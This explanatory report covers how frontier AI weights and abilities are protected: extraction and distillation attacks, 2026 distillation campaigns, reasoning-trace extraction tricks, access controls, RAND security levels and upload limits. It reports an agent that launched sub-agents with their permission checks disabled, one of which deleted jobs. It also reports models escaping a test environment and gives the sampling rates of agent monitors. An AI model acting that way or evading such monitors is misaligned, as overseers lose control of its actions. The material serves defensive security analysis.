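Guarding the weights file does not fully protect a model's abilities, because each answer a hosted model gives contains a little information about the model. Outsiders can use that information for extraction, which recovers some of the model's weights, or for distillation, which trains a different model on the answers until it acquires some of the same abilities. Extraction is currently a minor threat to large models, but distillation is a serious one and became a dispute between governments in 2026.

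### Recovering weights from answers

Extraction is easiest to follow with a very simple model, such as one that estimates the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of d facts about the borrower (x) by a weight (w), adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. The conversion is a standard formula that anyone can reverse:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

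Someone who submits a made-up borrower knows every x and receives p, so each query gives one equation. The equations share d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They recovered models hosted by Amazon with fewer than 1,500 queries each.

A language model has too many layers to solve this way, but Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of a commercial model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer turns a short internal list of numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens the model could produce next. The researchers collected enough of these scores to work out the length of the internal list and reconstruct the layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. This cost under $20 for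 two small OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack. In GPT-3, that layer holds about 618 million of the 175 billion weights, or 0.35%, so a thief who recovered it would still lack nearly all the weights needed for a working copy.

### Training a new model on the answers

To distil a model, the copier sends it many prompts, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes a model of its own to answer the same way. Engineers call the original the teacher and the copier's model the student. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before replying, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.

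Reasoning skills transfer well. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model is a clean example because the company was distilling its own model and had all of R1's reasoning traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about twenty times as large. When DeepSeek trained the original Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

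Training on a model's answers transfers broad knowledge poorly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly picked up its style and barely improved on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover.

The copier needs a strong model to begin with, along with the chips and engineers to train it, so distillation mainly helps companies that are already close behind. They get a new model with different weights, which is usually weaker than its teacher outside the areas they copied and doesn't improve when the teacher does. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has argued that distilled models'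 abilities may not last as methods of detecting distillation improve.

A distilled model can be dangerous even if it is weaker than the original. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic points out that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. It also reports that distillation can help a model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. Anthropic gives no figures for this, but it is plausible because better reasoning helps with most tasks.

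### The campaigns reported in 2026

In its September report, Anthropic attributes the following campaigns to Chinese companies. An exchange is one request and its answer, and the daily averages are total exchanges divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
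| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that people affiliated with Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Alibaba then used the text to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

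Z.AI ran its campaign shortly before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. According to Anthropic, Z.AI's researchers wrote hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model. They had tried Fable first but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Restricting those models seems to have protected them from direct copying, but Z.AI still released a model with similar hacking abilities about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. How much the distillation contributed is unknown.

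These figures come from a competitor, and outsiders can't check them. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September total, for a partly different period, is five times as large, so either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic had missed much of it. The counts also overstate how much training material the companies collected. Z.AI, for example, used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it already had.

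Three US agencies made a wider accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

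Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to use. Anthropic's own report describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.AI.

The word "core" could also mislead. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens of text, the total would be 151 billion tokens. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the enterprise business at Moonshot AI, has spoken of training on 20 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as much. Distilled text can only be a small part of such a model's training data, though it may matter far more than its volume suggests, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did.

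### What the accused companies reply

Huang denied in July that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its performance to Moonshot's own design work. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Kimi K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not explain how well it performed. But two months later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

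Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the charge about Fable by noting that Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July. The dates are a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the claim that it used them in the last stage of training, which can take days. Fable had also been on sale briefly in June, before the government order.

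Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

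### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

Kratsios described Moonshot's alleged distillation as stealing, and Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called it a "heist". According to Shen, several AI experts objected that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and reserves the word "illicit" for large, covert campaigns conducted without permission.

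Much of the argument about distillation comes from treating several acts as one. Opening accounts with stolen cards or someone else's login is fraud, whatever the account is for. A customer breaks a contract by training a rival model on the answers after agreeing not to. But according to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have agreed to any terms. "Theft" fits distillation poorly, since the developer still has its model and the copier never had the weights. For the spread of dangerous abilities, the label matters less than whether anyone can enforce the rules, and an American company is unlikely to be able to enforce its terms of use against a competitor in China.

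### Defences and what they cost

Developers have to sell a model's answers to customers while withholding them from copiers, who look much like customers. The simplest defence is to limit how many requests each account can make. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Under a limit of 50 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 60,000 accounts to keep up that pace, but the same limit would stop an honest programmer whose coding agent makes hundreds of requests in an afternoon. Moonshot spread its forwarded requests over 5,380 accounts, so each made fewer than six a day, too few to be caught by any limit customers would tolerate.

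Identity checks make each new account harder to get. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. They also don't stop people from using a verified company's stolen login or buying transcripts second-hand.

Looking for accounts that act together is more promising. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them as a group. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend that model developers and cloud companies share findings, since the copiers spread their requests over many suppliers. Developers therefore have to study their customers' behaviour closely and share some of what they learn with competitors. They also have to act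 fast. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the material they collect is less useful. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it. According to the advisory, copiers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such changes.

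Hiding a model's reasoning traces is meant to protect the material most valuable to anyone copying it. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, with a coded reference in place of the full text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened a new session and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes the reasoning, a common way to get Claude to reveal it.

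In October, security researchers at Xint reported a similar weakness in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Hiding traces also has a downside for safety, because customers and outside researchers can no longer read how a model reached its answer.

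### Know-how that leaves with people and documents

A rival can also learn techniques from the people who built a model. RAND's July 2026 report uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques that make models better, or cheaper to train or run. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company two years behind on technique would need about eight times as much computing for the same result.

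The study drew on 20 experts. Six of its 44 routes were not in RAND's earlier study of weights. Five of these involve people: surveillance outside the office, surveillance inside it, someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder, friendly questioning, and former employees. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model give away secrets. The experts considered several routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, feasible even for amateurs. They thought even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. In 2024, Axios notes, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

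RAND describes five levels of protection, each designed to stop one of its five classes of attacker. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third bans personal devices from AI research and divides secrets into formal compartments. The fourth requires staff to report relationships and accept strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth rules out remote work, provides living quarters on site and keeps anyone from working across the most secret compartments. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so a company that reached the fifth level would slow down the work it was protecting. The experts disagreed about whether the protection justified the slowdown.

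Stealing a technique doesn't always gain rivals much, because they may discover it themselves within weeks. But a stolen technique can improve every model they build afterwards, while a stolen weights file contains only one model.

### How much time control over the weights still buys

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model immediately. Others have to wait for another company to build a comparable one, though distillation and leaked know-how shorten the wait. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, and that lag already reflects any help their developers got from distillation and leaks. So control over the weights keeps others from having a comparable model for a few months after the original goes on sale. The delay is probably longer for a model that stays inside the company, because outsiders can't collect its answers.

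Nobody has measured how much longer the lag would be without distillation. Stopping distillation might lengthen it a good deal if the US agencies are right that it is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but only a little if Huang and Ball are right about Kimi K3. A company that can pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights would presumably reach today's frontier eventually without distillation, which suggests that even perfect defences against it would add months rather than years.

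A criminal group that can't train its own model has to wait until somebody publishes one. Distillation shortens that wait only because several of the companies doing it, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, release their weights. Stolen weights would also help companies that distill, because a company with its own copy of the model could generate as many answers as it liked, with the full reasoning, and no developer could ban its accounts.

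## Controls on who can reach the weights

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities, but anyone who wants the whole model needs the weights file. A developer can protect the file with controls that apply equally to an engineer who has a good reason to use it and to an intruder using that engineer's login. Each control has known ways of failing, so developers combine them.

### Few copies in known places

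The simplest control is to keep few copies of the weights, all on a small number of central systems. This prevents losses through forgotten backups, such as Uber's, and gives the security team less to watch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report by the security blog ai.rud.is, lists ten controls that Anthropic applies to its weights, including one that restricts where in the cloud staff can store files.

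As a model becomes more popular, it has to run on more machines that need its weights, so the number of copies becomes harder to limit. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven. Central storage slows research, because anyone who wants to test an unfinished model must request it instead of making a copy. It also creates a more attractive target, because one break-in may expose every model in the store.

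### Encryption and keys

Developers encrypt weights in storage and as they move between machines, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. A typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, compared with 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3's weights. The key is small enough to stay inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key on request without releasing it.

A spy can carry a stolen key out on a scrap of paper. The company also needs spare keys, because losing the only one would mean losing the model, and it has to guard each spare. An intruder who can't read the key may still manage to log in as someone with permission to use it.

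Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Chips can't calculate with encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the machine decrypts them into its memory, where anyone who controls the machine can read them.

The encryption may also be less secure than it was. RAND thought in 2024 that only a few states could break the main methods. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect the methods that protect weights.

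### Using a model without reading its file

Most employees who work with a model don't need access to its weights. A developer can instead give them a program that accepts prompts and returns answers, or one that fine-tunes the model without letting the result leave the protected machines. Someone who steals an employee's login can then use the model until the company cuts off access, but doesn't get a copy of the weights. RAND includes such copy-resistant interfaces in its requirements for SL3.

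Anthropic benefited from this difference in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. This may be the April intrusion that Bloomberg reported. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the route had been open for several weeks, including about two weeks for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

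An interface that is too flexible doesn't protect the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings want to read its intermediate calculations, and engineers want to run their own code on the machines that hold it. A tool that runs any code next to the weights will also run code that copies them. Narrower tools are safer, but each new kind of experiment then needs a new tool that someone has to check. Anthropic also uses allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. This blocks an intruder's copying software, though a flaw in an approved program could still let the intruder copy the weights.

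### Approval by several people

Some work does need the file itself. Anthropic requires two people to approve such access, so that one bribed or careless employee isn't enough. The benefit depends on how many people can give approval. Suppose that in any year a spy agency has a 0.1% chance of winning over each of them, independently of the others:

| People who can approve access | Chance that the agency wins over at least one | Chance that it wins over at least two |
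|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Shortening the access list and requiring two approvals reduce the risk much more together than either does alone. If each person on the list can act alone, the agency needs only one of them. Requiring two approvals lowers the risk from 63% to 26% with 1,000 people on the list, and from 4.9% to about 0.12% with 50.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers should cut the number of authorised people to the low tens. In this example, cutting the list to 50 provides most of the benefit, and going from 50 to 20 adds little once access requires two approvals. Developers also have to keep training runs going and repair their service at any hour, and 20 people spread over several shifts and sites might leave nobody on duty who can fix an urgent fault. Companies deal with this by allowing emergency exceptions,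 which an attacker can also exploit. Better interfaces would help because fewer people would need the file.

The example assumes that approvers decide independently and look at what they approve. But someone who receives dozens of requests a day may accept them all, and colleagues tend to trust each other. An attacker can also impersonate an approver. To make that harder, Anthropic requires hardware security keys, small devices needed to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough. It allows access only from authorised computers, rejects powerful commands from unapproved network locations, and makes the holders of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. A stolen session therefore expires within an hour, though that may be long enough to take a file if nothing limits the speed of copying.

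### Logs and alarms

Logs record who used the weights, when and from where, and anomaly detection flags departures from the usual pattern. Both help a company notice a theft in time to react and may deter employees who know they are being monitored, but neither directly blocks a theft.

The main difficulty is false alarms. If staff and software make a million legitimate requests a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team gets 1,000 false alarms daily. The team can raise the threshold, but a patient thief may then stay below it. Even a correct alarm is useless if people dismiss it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face break-in.

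Anthropic has published figures on how it monitors its own AI agents, which have some of the same permissions as its engineers. An agent that misbehaves, or that an attacker hijacks, is therefore much like an untrustworthy employee. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. At the 0.2% rate, an agent that made 100 suspicious requests would have about an 18% chance of having any of them checked. After further filtering, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. A tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

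The August report also describes an employee, not covered by the monitoring, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered this from the damage, but a thief who copies a file causes no noticeable damage. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm that. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

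### Insider programmes

An insider programme covers people who have permission to reach the weights. The company checks their backgrounds before granting access, limits what each person can reach, and looks for warning signs such as unusual downloads. It gives employees a safe way to report an approach from a stranger, and removes access as soon as someone changes jobs.

Such programmes reduce employees' privacy somewhat and can make a company suspicious of its own staff, especially those with family in rival countries. They also work better for governments than for companies, which have no intelligence service to tell them that an applicant works for a foreign state. Gekker and colleagues recommend vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI, and want governments to share classified information about threats with developers.

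Background checks also go out of date, because an employee who was honest when hired may later fall into debt or receive a threat. Senior people are a particular risk because they can often override the controls. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers restrict every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO". Contractors and the employees of cloud partners may have physical or technical access without being part of the developer's programme.

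### Isolated networks

Isolating the computers that hold the weights from the internet forces attackers to rely on a person, a supplier or a physical break-in, all of which take more effort and carry more risk than hacking from abroad. A weaker version, which Anthropic uses, is to divide the network into segments so that someone who breaks into office email can't go straight to the weights.

RAND noted in 2024 that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. A company could isolate its training and research but would still need connected copies for its customers. It could also give the strongest protection to unreleased models, which have no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly have such models.

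Isolating systems slows the people who work on them. They can't download a software library or use an outside service without permission, and they can't easily work from home. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants both companies to isolate systems, tighten controls on suppliers and restrict employees' access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that these steps could slow model development.

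No useful network is completely closed, because someone has to bring software in and take results out. In July, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a connection used for such transfers.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects the weights while a model is running, which ordinary encryption can't do. The chip contains a secret key that its maker installed at the factory. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with this key. The developer's key service sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved software. The weights are then readable only inside the protected part of the chip, and even a technician with full control of the machine's operating system sees scrambled data.

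Encrypting the memory that holds the weights is useful for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their models mostly on other companies' machines. But all the chips that handle the weights, and the connections between them, have to support it. Encryption also takes some time and makes faults harder to diagnose, because engineers can't read the system's memory.

Confidential computing still requires the developer to trust the chip maker, and a flaw in the approved software can release the weights. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also repeatedly extracted secrets from protected chips. Gekker and colleagues therefore list another project, a tamper-proof module built specifically to hold weights. Their participants ranked it eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. Formal verification, ranked ninth, means proving mathematically that a system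 can't take certain actions, such as sending out its weights without permission.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND combined these controls into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. From SL3 up, RAND also requires a minimum number of independent layers between an attacker and the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures it adds | Independent layers |
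|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic good practice, such as prompt software updates | No set number |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | A thorough professional security programme | No set number |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Centralised weights, copy-resistant interfaces, an insider programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | Stricter isolation and stronger protection of weights in use | 4 |
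| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | Fully isolated networks and specialised hardware | 8 |

The requirement for independence matters more than the number. Suppose each layer stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets through two of them with a probability of 0.1^2, or 1%, through four with a probability of 0.01%, and through eight about once in 100 million attempts. Now suppose that there is also a 1% chance of a single failure that defeats all the layers at once, such as the theft of an administrator's account that controls every one of them. The probability of a successful attack is then:

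| Layers | All layers independent | With a 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

Adding six layers to the original two only halves the risk in this case. A company that manages eight security products from one account doesn't have eight layers in RAND's sense.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, because some of the hardware didn't exist and a company can't buy a state's knowledge of other states' methods. A standard for SL5 that appeared in May 2026 gives developers a target to design towards, but it doesn't provide the missing hardware.

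Gekker and colleagues' agenda, published in July, suggests that much is still missing. The industry, government and research leaders they consulted still wanted somebody to design the tamper-proof module. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming, or simulated attacks by skilled testers, as the second most cost-effective project, and protocols for auditing AI companies' security as the seventh most important. Without agreed tests, a developer that believed it had reached SL5 would struggle to convince anyone else. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important project, which suggests that they don't expect technical defences to be enough.

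Some of the agenda's authors could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI developers, and two of the three are co-founders who own shares in it. One co-founder, Dan Lahav, also helped write RAND's 2024 study. The agenda discloses Irregular's interest, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias. The need for audits is still plausible, because outsiders can see little of these companies' security.

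### How far OpenAI and Anthropic have got

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Rosen told the newspaper that the two companies "are not even fully" at SL3 and that defending against a highly capable state such as China would require much stronger protection. Attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also put the leading developers at roughly SL3 earlier in the year.

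Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since an outsider may miss defences that a company keeps secret, but they may also miss weaknesses, so the true level could be higher or lower.

The objection also doesn't undermine the main finding, because Anthropic concedes it. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report says that Anthropic's protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown flaws. The report adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these threats. Faisal notes that Anthropic also says it is investing heavily to meet that standard.

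Anthropic's own account gives some support to the claim that it falls short of SL3. RAND designed SL3 to withstand insiders as well as criminal syndicates, but Anthropic excludes the most sophisticated insiders from the threats its protections are meant to withstand. The company calls these protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3", which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, although a developer could meet ASL-3 in full without reaching SL3.

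Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls on the published list, but it redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. It has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but readers can't tell whether two-party approval, for example, applies to every copy of the weights or only to some. This makes an audit by someone with full access more valuable.

Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. Better AI models are improving attackers' skills faster than defences can mature. And as the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to anyone who wants its models without safeguards. A developer that restricts these other routes therefore also needs stronger protection against theft.

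OpenAI has a similar rating, and less is known about its defences. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Financial Times report. Hacktron's break-in in July is some evidence that a small, capable team can reach at least OpenAI's internal code.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic has changed what it promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The July version sets out both:

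| When a model can | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of misuse | Security roughly equal to SL4 |
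| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly equal to SL4, and strict controls on all insiders |

For the two more dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends SL4 security, which it doesn't have and doesn't promise to reach alone. It has judged that Mythos 5.1 has the ability in the first row but can't replace the experts in the second, so by its account its current models don't yet call for SL4. The more pressing case is AI research. The August report still rates the risk from automated research as low, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is less confident than before because its models have reached the top of its best tests. If a model passes the AI research threshold before the company reaches SL4, the policy doesn't require it to stop.

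Anthropic sets out its more ambitious plans in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals. By April 2026 the company had chosen and started two "moonshot" projects, its term for attempts at unprecedented levels of security. It has redacted parts of the public roadmap, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Publishing goals puts some pressure on a company, but much less when outsiders can't read all of them.

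The other three large American developers took different approaches in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. OpenAI's framework described its own security controls instead of adopting a RAND level. It required controls before OpenAI deployed a model with High capability, and stronger ones during the development of a model at the next level, Critical. Meta said in its framework that it would restrict a high-risk model to a small research team and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Google DeepMind's wording is the easiest for an outsider to test, because RAND's scale has a published definition, while Meta's is the hardest, because only Meta can say what is commercially practicable.

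### Whether Anthropic met its earlier standard

The 2025 policy led to a dispute about whether Anthropic was keeping its word. In May 2025 the company announced that it had put its ASL-3 standard into effect. It described measures aimed at non-state attackers, including two-party approval, limits on outgoing data and control over the software on employees' computers.

Critics replied that hundreds of people still had the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, and that many of them didn't work for Anthropic. The company treated such people as sophisticated insiders, so the standard didn't cover them. The critics thought few readers of the policy would have understood "insider" to include people at other companies whose interests conflict with Anthropic's.

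If the exclusion covers anyone with privileged access, regardless of employer, Anthropic may well have met its standard. But the company says its protections cover corporate espionage, and some of its cloud suppliers are also its competitors. A standard against corporate spies that excludes people inside a competitor's data centre has a large gap, even if the policy permits it. Confidential computing would narrow that gap more than rewording the policy would. RAND's public definitions are useful in disputes like this because a company that writes its own standard also decides what its terms mean.

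### Why competition discourages spending on security

A developer has its own reasons to protect weights that cost billions of dollars to produce, but a theft also harms people outside the company. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a security programme costing $100 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. The programme would save the company an average of $60 million a year (0.06 × $1 billion), which is less than it costs. It would save the company and everyone else a combined average of $660 million a year (0.06 × $11 billion). A company that considers only its own interests would therefore reject a programme worth more than six times its price.

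Competition discourages strict controls on access. Strict approval rules and isolated networks slow a developer's researchers, so a rival that accepts more risk can release its next model sooner. Customers who then switch to the rival are unlikely to know how well either company protects its weights. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what developers say about the risks and what they spend on security. Mehta quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

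One company's effort also achieves less when others hold similar models. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of losing an equally dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. If one developer makes theft impossible, that chance falls only to 19%. If all three cut their own risk to 2%, it falls to about 6%. The weakest developer may be one other than the two that the Financial Times wrote about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, another American developer, a failing grade for overall safety, although that grade doesn't measure weight security specifically.

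Anthropic uses this reasoning to justify its new policy. It argues that if careful developers paused development to build defences while others carried on, those with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is stronger against pausing development than against spending more on security, which a company can do without pausing. It also gives each developer a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

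The company's partial solution is to promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the relevant competitors are doing so too. If several developers made the same promise, none would have to fall behind by acting alone. But each would need reliable evidence of the others' security, and Gekker and colleagues list the auditing protocols that could provide it among the things still to be developed.

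Governments could require developers to secure their weights and also reduce the cost of doing so. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in measures that no company can justify commercially, and Rosen wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. A company defending itself against a foreign intelligence service would benefit from both, since it can't learn on its own which of its employees, suppliers or machines the service is targeting.

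## Limits on how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which helps when access controls have failed to keep an intruder out. It relies on the weights being far larger than the answers users need. A page of text takes up about three kilobytes, while Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, the equivalent of about 520 million pages.

*Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes a hypothetical data centre whose outgoing cable physically can't carry more than a set amount of data, with several independent devices measuring the traffic. Users' requests can come in freely, since only outgoing data counts towards the cap. Even an intruder who controlled every computer inside couldn't send the weights out faster than the cable allowed.

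The cap has to leave room for customers' answers, so it works best if a model's total output is small compared with its weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a version of the same essay, argues that the two could be similar in size for a developer's best model. In its example, a future 100-terabyte model writes a short book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. If the developer could compress those books very heavily, they would take up about 10 terabytes.

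Open-weight models, at least, have not grown that large. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), the Harvard researcher Roy Rinberg guesses that a frontier model takes up about a terabyte, and that OpenAI produces about that much text a day. If so, an upload cap just high enough to serve customers would delay a thief by about a day. From the start, Greenblatt gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out all but physical theft, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

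When Anthropic announced its egress limits in May 2025, it expected them to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to take the weights before anyone noticed. This implies they weren't that low yet. Setting the limits also required the company to work out how data flows out of its systems, which the company says improved its ability to detect intrusions.

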